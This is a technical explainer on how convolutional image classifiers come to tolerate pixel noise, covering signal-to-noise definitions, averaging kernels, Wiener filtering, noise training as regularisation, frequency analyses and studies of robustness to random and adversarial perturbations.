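# How neural networks learn to filter out noise, and how to find the filter in their weights

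## What it means for a network to filter out noise

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into an answer, such as the name of the object in it, by passing the pixel values through a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic. The numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training. An algorithm adjusts them a little at a time until the network's answers on a large set of example images are mostly right. If some of those images contain random speckle, the network is usually far more accurate on speckled images than one trained only on clean images, and the difference must come from its weights.

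In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) tested eight standard networks and 20 people on photographs blended with pixel noise. On average, the networks named half the objects correctly when the object made up about 54% of the blend, while people needed about 26%. After one of the networks, the 19-layer VGG-19, was trained on noisy images, it beat all 20 people. The researchers measured which layers' responses had become steadier, but left the question of how the network achieves this to further research.

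### The parts of a convolutional network

A *kernel* is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and records the sum of the products. It then moves the kernel one pixel and repeats. The grid of sums from one kernel is a *channel*, and each position in a channel is a *unit*. A layer with 64 kernels has 64 channels, and each kernel in the next layer usually takes all 64 as input.

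The *bias* is a constant that the network adds to every total in a channel. A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Pooling* shrinks a channel by replacing each small block with its largest value or its mean. *Batch normalisation* subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned multiplier and a learned offset. All of these numbers stay fixed after training, so batch normalisation amounts to another multiplication and another bias. A bias read off the weights will be wrong unless it includes that step.

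This example passes a row of six pixels through these steps twice, once clean and once with the noise (+1, 0, 0, −1, 0, +1) added. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right one, so it responds to edges.

| Step | Clean row | Noisy row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 | 3, 2, 2, 7, 8, 9 |
| Kernel (−1, 0, 1) | 0, 6, 6, 0 | −1, 5, 6, 2 |
| Bias of −2 | −2, 4, 4, −2 | −3, 3, 4, 0 |
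| ReLU | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 3, 4, 0 |
| Largest of each pair | 4, 4 | 3, 4 |

The false responses in the flat parts of the row, −1 and 2, are gone by the fourth line. The error at the edge remains, because the kernel gives 5 where it should give 6 and the ReLU passes that 5 on unchanged. Whether this layer has filtered the noise depends on what "filtering" and "noise" mean.

### Kinds of noise

Noise is random variation that carries no information about the correct output. *Additive Gaussian noise* adds an independent random number to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It looks like television static. *Spatially correlated noise* adds similar numbers to neighbouring pixels, so it looks more like clouds. To make theirs, Jang and colleagues averaged the amplitude spectra of their 800 test images, which measure roughly how strong the coarse and fine patterns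 in each image are. They then assigned random phases, which scatters those patterns, and transformed the result back to pixels. *Salt-and-pepper noise* sets a random fraction of the pixels to pure black or pure white. Unlike Gaussian noise, it removes all information about the original values of the pixels it changes.

A filter that works on one type of noise may not work on another. When Jang and colleagues trained a network on only Gaussian noise or only correlated noise, it improved specifically on the type it was trained on. However, the Gaussian-trained network also did well on salt-and-pepper noise, a transfer that Geirhos and colleagues had not found in an earlier study.

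The usual measure of noise severity is the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), the power of the informative part of a quantity divided by the power of its noise, where power means variance or mean square. Jang and colleagues instead report the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio, which is the weight w in the blend wS + (1 − w)N, where S is the object image and N is the noise image. Lowering w from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the ratio of amplitudes from 1 to 1/4, which cuts the SNR by a factor of 16. Blending also makes the object fainter, which plain additive noise does not, so a network trained on blends has to handle low contrast as well.

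The main subject here is noise in the input, but randomness also occurs elsewhere. Some arises inside the network, for example when the hardware computes imprecisely or a training method switches units off at random. Label noise is an error in the label rather than the picture, such as a cat tagged as a dog. The weights can also look random, since training starts from random numbers and may leave many of them nearly unchanged. But the weights are the same for every image, so they are not noise in the sense used here, even if they are poorly understood.

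### A fall in relative size

A layer filters out noise if it reduces the noise relative to the signal, so that the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is higher at its output than at its input.

To filter out noise, a layer must reduce it relative to the signal, not just in absolute size. Suppose a quantity has signal power 100 and noise power 25, an SNR of 4. A layer that halves every value cuts both powers by a factor of four, to 25 and 6.25. The SNR is still 4, and the next layer can undo the change by doubling every value. If only the absolute size of the noise mattered, the best layer would be one that outputs zero for every image, which removes all the signal too.

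To apply the definition to a unit deep in a network, write a(x + ε) for its output when the clean image is x and the noise is ε. Then

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an activation a compares how much it varies with the clean input x to how much it varies with the noise ε added to that input. To compute it, take the variance across inputs of the activation's mean over noise, and divide by the mean across inputs of its variance over noise: SNR = Var_x[Mean_ε a(x + ε)] ÷ Mean_x[Var_ε a(x + ε)].

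The numerator measures how much the unit's average response differs from one image to another, and the denominator measures how much its response to a single image varies as the noise changes. For a classifier, the numerator should include only differences that help distinguish the classes. A unit that responds to the brightness of the sky may have a high SNR by this formula but be useless for telling a jeep from a sports car.

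For small noise, the *Jacobian* approximates how a network's output changes. It is the matrix J of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its entry (i, j) gives the change in output i per unit change in pixel j. To first order, f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε. In a ReLU network with max pooling, this is exact as long as the noise switches no unit on or off and does not change which input is largest in any pooling block. If the noise has covariance Σ, the output noise has covariance JΣJᵀ. But J also maps a small difference s between two clean images to Js, so a small Jacobian shows only that the network shrinks small input changes. Whether it filters out noise depends on how J's effect on noise compares with its effect on the differences that matter.

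Jang and colleagues avoided the scaling problem by correlating each layer's response to a clean image with its response to the noisy version, since halving a layer's responses doesn't change the correlation. However, if much of a layer's activity is the same for every image, the correlation will be high whether or not the layer retains any information about the object. They also trained a separate classifier on each layer's activity, which tests more directly whether that information remains.

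### No layer can add information

A filter cannot restore information about the clean image that the noise has destroyed. Each layer computes its output from its input and from weights that are the same for every image, so it has no other access to the clean image. This limit is known in information theory as the data-processing inequality, I(C; H) ≤ I(C; X), where C is the clean image, X is the noisy one, H is any function of X, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If a layer produces the same output for two noisy images, later layers cannot distinguish them.

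A layer raises the signal-to-noise ratio by discarding more noise than signal. For example, the average of nine neighbouring pixels is a less noisy measurement of local brightness than any one of them, but it loses the fine detail within those pixels. The weights add general information about what images look like, learned in training. This lets the network estimate the clean image well, but it provides no new evidence about the particular input image.

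Filtering means choosing what to discard, and a classifier can discard nearly all the information in its input. Jang and colleagues gave VGG-19 images of 224 by 224 pixels, or just over 50,000 grey values each, while a choice among 16 categories takes at most four bits.

### What high dimensions give for free

Even without a learned filter, a network resists random noise rather well, for geometric reasons. Noise resistance alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a filter.

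A linear classifier computes w·x + b and answers according to the sign. Its decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to w. If an image is a distance r from that surface, the shortest way to change the answer is to move the image by r straight along w. In d dimensions, a random unit vector has d components whose squares add up to one, so its component along w is typically only about 1/√d. A random perturbation therefore moves the image almost entirely parallel to the boundary, and it needs a length of about r√d to cover the distance r towards it.

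Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this and a more general result. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace that changes the answer has length r√(d/m), up to constants that do not depend on d. The factor √(d/m) falls from √d for purely random noise (m = 1) to 1 in the worst case (m = d). The result also holds for nonlinear networks if the boundary is flat enough, meaning that its curvature times r stays below a constant multiple of m/d.

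For the three-colour images used as input by networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, √d is close to 400. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four trained networks and found the average perturbation within 10% of the prediction. However, their table stops at m/d = 1/100, well short of a single random direction, and the flatness condition becomes stricter as m shrinks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) supplied much of the missing evidence. Franceschi and colleagues added several types of random noise to ImageNet photographs, and the same kind of estimate predicted well how much VGG-19 could tolerate. Their analysis also predicted that most of the photographs would keep their label after heavy rounding of their pixel values, and most did at about three bits, without any special training of VGG-19.

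The protection depends on the noise being spread over many directions. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, scaled so that its total variance is 1, Franceschi and colleagues replace √d by a factor of order ‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖. If Σ spreads the variance evenly over all directions, this is √d again. If the noise is so smooth that its variance is spread evenly over only 100 directions, and the classifier uses only those directions, the factor drops to √100 = 10. If the noise has no component along w, it does no harm at any strength. Correlated noise can therefore be much more or much less harmful than static, depending on how much it overlaps with the directions the classifier uses.

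Standard networks can still fail under heavy noise. The formula fixes only the ratio between the random noise a network tolerates and the smallest harmful perturbation, r. If r is tiny, r√d may still be smaller than the noise in a badly degraded picture. In the study by Jang and colleagues, most of the standard networks lost accuracy steeply as the object's share of the blend fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Tolerating random noise hundreds of times larger than the smallest harmful perturbation doesn't show that a network has learned to filter noise, because any sufficiently flat boundary would produce the same result. A claim of learned filtering needs a comparison with the same architecture trained on clean images and tested under the same noise.

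### Random and adversarial perturbations

An *adversarial* perturbation is chosen to make the network err while changing the image as little as possible, usually by following the network's derivatives. It is not noise as defined above, because its content depends on the network and the image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations in theory. One network in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0% under attack.

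*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) links a network's error rate in random noise to the distance between a clean image and the nearest error. If the boundary is flat and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at rate μ, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For the small colour images in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values each, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Real networks roughly matched this formula.

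Training with Gaussian noise and training on adversarial examples each increased both the σ that a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, but noise training had a larger effect on σ and adversarial training had a larger effect on the distance. If the boundary were perfectly flat, the two quantities would rise in proportion, so the two kinds of training may shape the boundary differently. However, Ford and colleagues could only estimate the distances, using an attack that searched no further than 1. Evidence from an adversarially trained network is therefore only suggestive for a noise-trained one.

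Recent measurements support the flat picture along random directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around CIFAR-10 images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. They found it close throughout the space that these directions span, with no sign that errors sit in isolated pockets. The boundary curved noticeably less in random subspaces than in the adversarial ones. Geometry does not explain why r is so small, however. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank one set of photographs to a range of sizes and found that adversarial examples become easier to build as resolution increases. But real image classes violated the assumptions of the theories that would explain this by geometry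 alone, and the paper leaves the cause open.

### Four candidates, and what would identify one

Four mechanisms could raise the SNR inside a network beyond this baseline.

- *Averaging*: a unit takes a weighted sum of inputs whose noise is at least partly independent, so that the signal adds up while the noise partly cancels.
- *Redundancy*: several units carry the same information, and a disturbance to one of them matters little.
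- *Thresholds and gates*: a unit with a negative bias stays at zero until its input is large enough, as in the flat parts of the row above, or, more generally, one quantity controls whether another gets through.
- *Error correction*: later layers move a disturbed activation back towards one of the values that the network has learned to use.

A network may well use several of these at once, and they can look alike from the outside. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) gives a measure that bounds, with high probability, a network's error under a given perturbation of its inputs. The measure treats the network as a black box, so it takes little compute but cannot distinguish an averaging network from a thresholding one.

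Identifying a mechanism in the weights means describing specific parameters well enough to predict what happens when someone changes them. "The network averages" is too vague to be proven wrong. A testable description specifies an experiment and its expected result. For example, we might claim that twelve particular first-layer kernels average over five pixels. We would then predict that if we replace them with kernels that respond the same way to edges but read from only one pair of pixels, noise in the next layer will rise by a specific amount and accuracy on clean images will hardly change.

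*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compares a standard AlexNet, an early image classifier, with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's first-layer kernels looked much smoother. Adding Gaussian noise to the input hardly changed the roughness of its first-layer channels, while those of the standard network became rougher. The smooth kernels could plausibly be filtering out the noise, but the two networks also differ in all their other weights, so the comparison cannot show how much of the robustness comes from these kernels. The measure of smoothness, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring weights, so it also falls when a kernel merely shrinks. In a third pair of networks, built on the ResNet-50 design, average total variation was slightly higher in the robust network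 (19.96) than in the standard one (18.35). The missing step is to roughen the smooth kernels, leave all other weights unchanged, and test whether as much noise gets through as the proposed filter would predict.

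## Averaging and linear filtering

A smooth kernel, like those Chen and colleagues found in the first layer of their adversarially trained AlexNet, gives neighbouring pixels similar weights and so averages over them. This averaging is linear, so a few lines of algebra give its exact effect on noise.

### The noise in a weighted sum

Suppose a kernel has n weights k₁, …, kₙ, and the pixel under weight kᵢ holds a signal sᵢ plus noise εᵢ with mean zero and variance σ². The output is Σkᵢsᵢ + Σkᵢεᵢ. The variance of the noise term is the mean of (Σkᵢεᵢ)², which expands into products kᵢkⱼεᵢεⱼ. If the noise at different pixels is independent, every product with i ≠ j averages to zero, which leaves

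output noise variance = σ² Σkᵢ² = σ²‖k‖².

If the signal is locally constant, so that every pixel under the kernel holds the same value s, the output signal is sΣkᵢ. The SNR rises from s²/σ² to s²(Σkᵢ)² / (σ²Σkᵢ²), a gain of

G = (Σkᵢ)² / Σkᵢ².

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves G unchanged. A kernel that reads a single pixel has G = 1. A 3 by 3 box, with nine weights of 1/9, has G = 1 / (9 × 1/81) = 9, the highest possible value for nine weights. The binomial kernel applies the weights 1-2-1 in both directions, so its rows are (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1). Its weights add up to 16 and their squares to 36, so G = 16²/36, or about 7.1.

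These gains depend on the noise being independent across pixels. If the noise has covariance Σ, the output variance is kᵀΣk, and if all nine pixels carry the same error, the box has a gain of only 1. Averages over units inside a network also lose some of their benefit when the units read the same noisy pixels, because their errors are correlated. Averaging also requires the noise to have mean zero, which is no longer true after the noise passes through a ReLU.

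Averaging blurs fine detail. For a signal that isn't constant, the gain is the square of the kernel's response to that signal at unit height, divided by Σkᵢ². The table gives this gain for a flat patch, a straight line one pixel wide and a single bright pixel, each centred under the kernel.

| Kernel | Flat patch | One-pixel line | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 by 3 box | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
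| Binomial | 7.1 | 1.8 | 0.44 |

The box reduces the line to a third of its height, which cuts the line's power by the same factor as the noise power. It cuts the single pixel's SNR by a factor of nine. The binomial kernel improves SNR less on flat patches but keeps more of the detail.

Many first-layer kernels detect edges, and their weights sum to about zero, so G is close to zero for them. They can still reduce noise by averaging along the edge. For a vertical edge of height h, the row kernel (−1, 0, 1) has response h and noise variance 2σ². Stacking three copies of it gives the Prewitt kernel, a standard edge detector, with response 3h and noise variance 6σ², so the SNR triples. The Sobel kernel doubles the weight of the middle row. Its response is 4h and its noise variance is 12σ², so its SNR is about 2.7 times that of the single row.

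Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015), in *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, tested how averaging affects a classifier's accuracy on noisy images. They added Gaussian noise to images that a network had classified correctly, then blurred them with a 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel before passing them to the network. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, blurring lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 90.7% when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale of 0 to 255), but raised it from 42.4% to 65.3% at a standard deviation of 40. Blurring began to help at a standard deviation between 10 and 15. Part of the loss at low noise may have occurred because the network was trained on sharp images.

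The formula explains the size of the benefit for this network. The blurring kernel has Σkᵢ² ≈ 0.41, so it reduces the noise's standard deviation from 40 to about 26. Without blurring, the network's accuracy at a standard deviation of 25 was 67.8%, close to the 65.3% it reached with blurring at 40. The same calculation overestimates the benefit for AlexNet, which reached only 73.8% with blurring at 40, compared with 86.7% without blurring at 25. This is probably because AlexNet's large first-layer kernels, 11 pixels wide, already average out some of the fine noise that the blur removes. Gains from successive averages don't multiply, because the first average correlates the noise in neighbouring values.

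### The best linear filter

How much to average depends on how finely the signal varies compared with the noise. The Fourier transform makes this precise by writing an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, and high-frequency waves alternate from pixel to pixel. Convolution with a symmetric kernel multiplies each wave by a number, and these numbers make up the kernel's *frequency response*.

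Let S and N be the power of the signal and the noise at one frequency, and let w be the number by which the filter multiplies that frequency. If signal and noise are uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the result is

(1 − w)²S + w²N.

The first term is the signal that the filter loses, and the second is the noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = S / (S + N).

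This is the *Wiener filter*, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It passes 90% of the amplitude where the signal has nine times the power of the noise, and 10% where the noise has nine times the power of the signal.

Multiplying a frequency by w scales its signal and noise equally, so the SNR at that frequency stays the same. The filter improves the SNR when frequencies are added together, as they are in each pixel. If an image has only the two frequencies just described, with S = 9 and N = 1 at one and S = 1 and N = 9 at the other, its pixels have signal power 10 and noise power 10, an SNR of 1. The Wiener filter reduces the signal power to 7.3 and the noise power to 0.9, which raises the SNR to about 8. A classifier benefits in the same way if it adds up evidence from many frequencies, although its ideal weights may differ from the Wiener values. The Wiener filter minimises the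 error in the whole image, while a classifier can drop even a strong frequency if it is the same in every class.

The same rule applies to directions in pixel space other than waves. If clean images have covariance S and the noise has covariance Σ, both with mean zero, the best linear estimate of the clean image is S(S + Σ)⁻¹ times the noisy image. For independent pixel noise of variance σ², this matrix multiplies the image's component along each eigenvector of S, or principal direction of the clean images, by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the variance of the clean images in that direction. This factor is close to 1 when λ is much larger than σ² and falls toward 0 as λ decreases, so the filter mainly suppresses the directions where noise dominates.

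*Low-pass filtering* is the case where the directions are waves and the noise dominates at high frequencies. It suits photographs with static, because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, while independent pixel noise has equal power at all frequencies. A local average is an approximate low-pass filter. Heravi and colleagues recommend Sobel over Prewitt because Sobel fully suppresses the highest-frequency pattern along the edge, which alternates from one pixel to the next, and Prewitt does not. However, the total power of independent noise that a kernel passes, over all frequencies, is σ²‖k‖². By that measure, Prewitt is slightly better on a long straight edge, with a gain of 3 compared with 2.7 for Sobel.

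*Projection* is the best filter when the noise is very strong but occupies only a few directions. It removes those directions entirely and leaves the rest alone. For example, if a flickering light adds the same random number to every pixel in a patch, averaging the patch passes that number on in full, but the kernel (−1, 0, 1) cancels it because its weights add up to zero. The same kernel works poorly against static because it adds the noise of two pixels. The right filter therefore depends on the covariance of the noise as well as its strength. Projection also removes any signal in the noisy directions, which in this example is the overall brightness of the patch.

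### How noisy training produces the filter

Nobody has to design such a filter, because training on noisy inputs produces it. Take a linear model that predicts a target t from an image x as w·x, and add fresh noise ε of variance σ² to each pixel every time the image comes up. The squared error is then (w·x − t + w·ε)². Averaged over the noise, the cross term disappears, because ε has mean zero and is independent of x and t. What remains is

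(w·x − t)² + σ²‖w‖².

The first term is the ordinary error on the clean image. The second is the variance of the noise in the weighted sum. It has the same form as the penalty in *ridge regression*, a standard method that discourages large weights. The result holds for noise of any strength and any distribution with this variance. For correlated noise, the penalty becomes wᵀΣw.

A small example shows how this leads to averaging. Suppose nine pixels all hold the same value s, and the model has to output s. On clean images, any weights that add up to 1 give zero error, including a weight of 1 on one pixel and 0 on the rest. Gradient descent on the clean error changes all nine weights by the same amount at every step, so any random initial differences between them remain. The noise penalty removes these differences because, for a given sum, it is lowest when the weights are equal. If s has mean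 square S, every weight ends up at S/(9S + σ²), which is close to 1/9 for weak noise and smaller for strong noise.

More generally, noise multiplies the clean solution by the same Wiener factor, λ/(λ + σ²), along each principal direction of the inputs, where λ is here the mean square of the inputs along that direction. The factor shrinks the solution along a direction with little variance even if that direction distinguishes the classes well, because the noise makes its evidence unreliable.

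For nonlinear networks, the result holds only approximately. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the output y(x + ε) in powers of the noise. The first-order terms average to zero. Two second-order terms remain, one with the squared first derivatives of the output and one with the error y − t times the second derivatives. At the minimum, the output is close to the average target for each input, so the second term vanishes to this order. For noise of variance η², training then minimises

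clean error + (η²/2) × mean of Σ(∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²,

where the clean error is half the squared error and the sum runs over all outputs k and inputs i. This sum is the squared size of the Jacobian, so the penalty is half the average output noise in the linear approximation. For cross-entropy, the error measure that most classifiers use, Bishop considered outputs between 0 and 1 and found the same penalty with a weight of 1/(yₖ(1 − yₖ)) on each squared derivative.

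The derivation assumes weak noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to output the average target. It also shows only that the two training objectives have the same minima, so the networks may take different paths during training and may differ if it stops early. Experiments commonly use noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 on pixel values from 0 to 1, which is too strong for a weak-noise expansion. Even where the result holds, it doesn't identify a mechanism, because averaging and a threshold that keeps a unit at zero both lower the derivatives.

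Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) made the effect of stronger noise clearer in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. They showed that noisy training replaces the target function with its convolution with the noise density, so the network learns a blurred version of the target, in which variations much finer than the noise disappear. They also point out that training needs many more presentations of the examples to average over the noise.

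### The order in which a linear network learns

In *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018) worked out how the filter develops during training. An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and a *denoising* autoencoder receives a noisy input and learns to output the clean version. Their network had two layers of weights and no ReLU, so its output was W₂W₁ times the input.

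They rotated the weights to line up with the principal directions of the data. If the weights start out aligned in this way, each direction evolves separately. Let w be the product of the two layers' weights along one direction, λ the variance of the data and σ² that of the noise (the paper multiplies both by the number of examples, which cancels). The loss for this direction is

½λ(1 − w)² + ½σ²w².

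This is half the error that the Wiener filter minimises, so training converges to w = λ/(λ + σ²). In simulations with λ = 1, the weight product settled at the predicted values of 1 without noise, 0.5 with noise of variance 1, and 1/6 with noise of variance 5.

During training, w follows an S-shaped curve to this value. When both layers start with small, equal weights, w grows at a rate proportional to w(λ − (λ + σ²)w). While w is small, this is nearly λw, so growth is exponential, faster for directions with more variance, and unaffected by the noise. The noise matters only later, when it lowers the value at which growth stops. If training stops early, the network will ignore low-variance directions even if its inputs were clean, because it hasn't learned them yet. A low-pass response in the weights therefore doesn't prove that the training inputs were noisy.

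Pretorius and colleagues compared this with *weight decay*, which penalises the squared weights of each layer directly. The two give the same final w if the decay strength, in the same units as λ, is λσ²/(λ + σ²). With σ² = 1, this strength is 0.91 for a direction with variance 10 and 0.09 for one with variance 0.1, so no single setting of weight decay reproduces the filter that noise produces. Unlike noise, weight decay also delays learning at the start.

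The measured weights of linear autoencoders closely followed the predicted curves on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, although those networks started from small random weights instead of aligned ones. Autoencoders with ReLUs behaved similarly, and noise shrank their response in each of the four strongest directions, but this evidence comes from a single training run per network. These results also don't show what a classifier will do, because an autoencoder has to reproduce everything in the image, while a classifier can also drop high-variance directions.

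### Frequencies in trained classifiers

Ordinary training does not seem to produce good low-pass filters. Heravi and colleagues plotted the frequency responses of seven first-layer kernels of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and found that they passed high frequencies as well as low and middle ones. High frequencies help identify objects in clean photographs. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a network on ImageNet photographs with all but the high frequencies removed. It reached 50% accuracy, although the images look almost blank to people.

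Yin and colleagues then measured how noise training changes the frequencies a classifier depends on. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise, drawing the noise strength at random for each batch of images. They then added a single wave of fixed strength to each test image and recorded the error rate, repeating this for every frequency. The clean-trained networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network showed the same pattern. When the researchers added random noise confined to a narrow band around the lowest frequency, the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones.

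A low-pass filter would make the same tradeoff, and an experiment supports the comparison. When Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of a network, its accuracy rose on images with noise or blur and fell on images with fog or reduced contrast, which mostly affect low frequencies. Noise training has the same effects. A linear filter is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but the wave test measures only the network's final answers, so the filtering could happen in any layer and need not be linear.

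Other evidence shows that a frequency account is incomplete. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. If only the power at each frequency mattered, training on this noise should have helped. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the noise damaging the images' natural statistics. A simpler difficulty is that photographs also have most of their power at low frequencies, so a linear filter cannot remove the noise without removing much of the picture.

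The second result comes from *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), which added waves of various frequencies, along with other distortions, to the training images. The resulting CIFAR-10 network was much less sensitive to waves at all frequencies. A low-pass filter could not achieve this, because it must let some frequencies through to preserve the image. Networks can therefore learn to resist noise by some other means with suitable training, and the same means could account for part of the resistance of a noise-trained network.

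### Smooth and large first-layer kernels

The kernels themselves provide more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the average total variation over all convolutional layers was lower in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, at 64 versus 110 for AlexNet and 23 versus 37 for GoogLeNet. Smaller weights alone could account for such a difference, though.

A second difference, which has received less attention, is that the edge detectors in the adversarially trained AlexNet were often black and white, while many of those in the standard network were coloured. A black-and-white kernel gives the red, green and blue values of a pixel equal weights. If the noise in the three colours is independent and the edge is equally strong in all of them, this triples the SNR compared with using one colour, just as stacking three rows does. However, the kernel cannot detect an edge between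 two colours of equal brightness.

Their test with Gaussian noise, which hardly changed the roughness of the adversarially trained AlexNet's first-layer channels, avoids the problem of scale. Shrinking a kernel lowers a channel's total variation on clean and noisy images by the same factor, so the ratio of the two doesn't change. However, the test measures only how much roughness the noise adds, so a kernel that removed most of the image's edges along with the noise could also pass. The network's lower accuracy on clean photographs, 40% compared with 57%, is consistent with such a loss of signal.

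If averaging over more pixels helps, larger kernels should help too. In *First line of defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) enlarged the first-layer kernels of several networks to 15 by 15 pixels and trained the networks on clean images. For a flat patch, a kernel of this size could raise the SNR by a factor of up to 225, compared with 9 for the usual 3 by 3 kernel. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with noise of standard deviation 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

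| Network | Clean, original | Clean, modified | Noisy, original | Noisy, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 91.26 | 83.09 | 73.32 | 78.43 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.29 | 87.14 | 44.08 | 80.18 |
| VGG16 | 92.42 | 80.44 | 75.06 | 67.14 |

The modified networks lost less accuracy when noise was added, but all three did worse on clean images, and VGG16 also did worse on noisy ones. If the new layer blurs fine detail, that would explain the lower accuracy on clean images. But Suresh and colleagues also increased the number of first-layer kernels, from 16 to 256 in ResNet20, and added a max-pooling step over 5 by 5 blocks, so the results do not isolate the effect of kernel size. A 15 by 15 kernel also doesn't necessarily average its inputs, since training could set all but a few of its weights to zero.

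Their measure of denoising is also flawed. It divides the peak value of the input image by the size of the disturbance after the first layer, so a layer that only halved its outputs would appear to denoise twice as well.

### Averaging over training examples

Training on noisy images involves a second kind of averaging, over examples instead of pixels. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where this averaging dominates. The networks were *multi-layer perceptrons*, which have no convolution and in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The training images came from three ten-class datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST). The researchers gave each pixel a probability p of being replaced by a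 random value, kept the labels correct and tested the networks on clean images.

With 75% of the pixels replaced, people can hardly recognise the training images, but networks trained on them correctly classified 80–90% of clean digits and 70–80% of clean clothing and characters. With 80% replaced, accuracy was still about 70% or more on all three sets, and it fell to the 10% expected from guessing only when nearly all the pixels were replaced. Each training image kept the same random pixels throughout training, so repeated viewing could not average them out. But each class had about 5,400 images, and even with 80% of pixels replaced, any given pixel still showed its true value in roughly 1,080 of them.

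To explain this, the paper analyses networks with infinitely wide layers and squared error. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that come from a fixed measure of similarity between images, the *neural tangent kernel* (which is unrelated to convolution kernels). For these networks, similarity depends on the images only through their overlap, the average product of corresponding pixels. The derivation then has four steps:

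1. If the training images are pure noise, they are all equally similar to each other on average, so the network has no reason to prefer one class.
2. If a small fraction ε = 1 − p of the signal survives, the overlap between a clean test image and a noisy training image rises by ε times their clean overlap.
3. The overlap between two different training images changes only in proportion to ε², because both are noisy, so it doesn't matter to first order.
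4. Adding up the overlaps of a test image with all the training images in a class gives its overlap with their average.

For a clean test image x with d pixels, and n training images per class, the output for class i is therefore approximately

constant + B·ε·n × (1/d) Σₖ xₖ(mᵢₖ − mₖ) + A·√(n/d)·ξᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the average clean image of class i, m is the average of all clean images, ξᵢ is a random variable with variance 1, and A and B are constants that depend on the architecture and the type of noise. The network compares the test image with the average of each class and picks the best match. This *nearest-class-average* rule holds for any depth and for a wide range of activation functions.

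The squared signal term grows as ε²n² and the squared random term as n/d, so the SNR of the output is proportional to ε²nd. If the surviving signal is halved, keeping the same SNR requires four times as many training images. Tahmassebpur and colleagues checked the dependence on n and d at p = 0.97 by varying the number of training images and enlarging the images. The plot of SNR against nd on logarithmic axes had a slope of 1.03, compared with a predicted slope of 1.

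Networks with 2,048 units per layer also matched the predicted outputs almost exactly at p = 0.97, after the researchers fitted two constants for each data set. But below about p = 0.9, the networks became more accurate than the rule predicts, so the accuracy of 70% at p = 0.8 depends partly on something other than class averages. The rule also works well only if the average image of a class looks like its members, which is true of centred digits but much less true of photographs in which an object can appear anywhere. The paper suggests that the derivation extends to other architectures with a suitable similarity measure, but it doesn't test convolutional networks.

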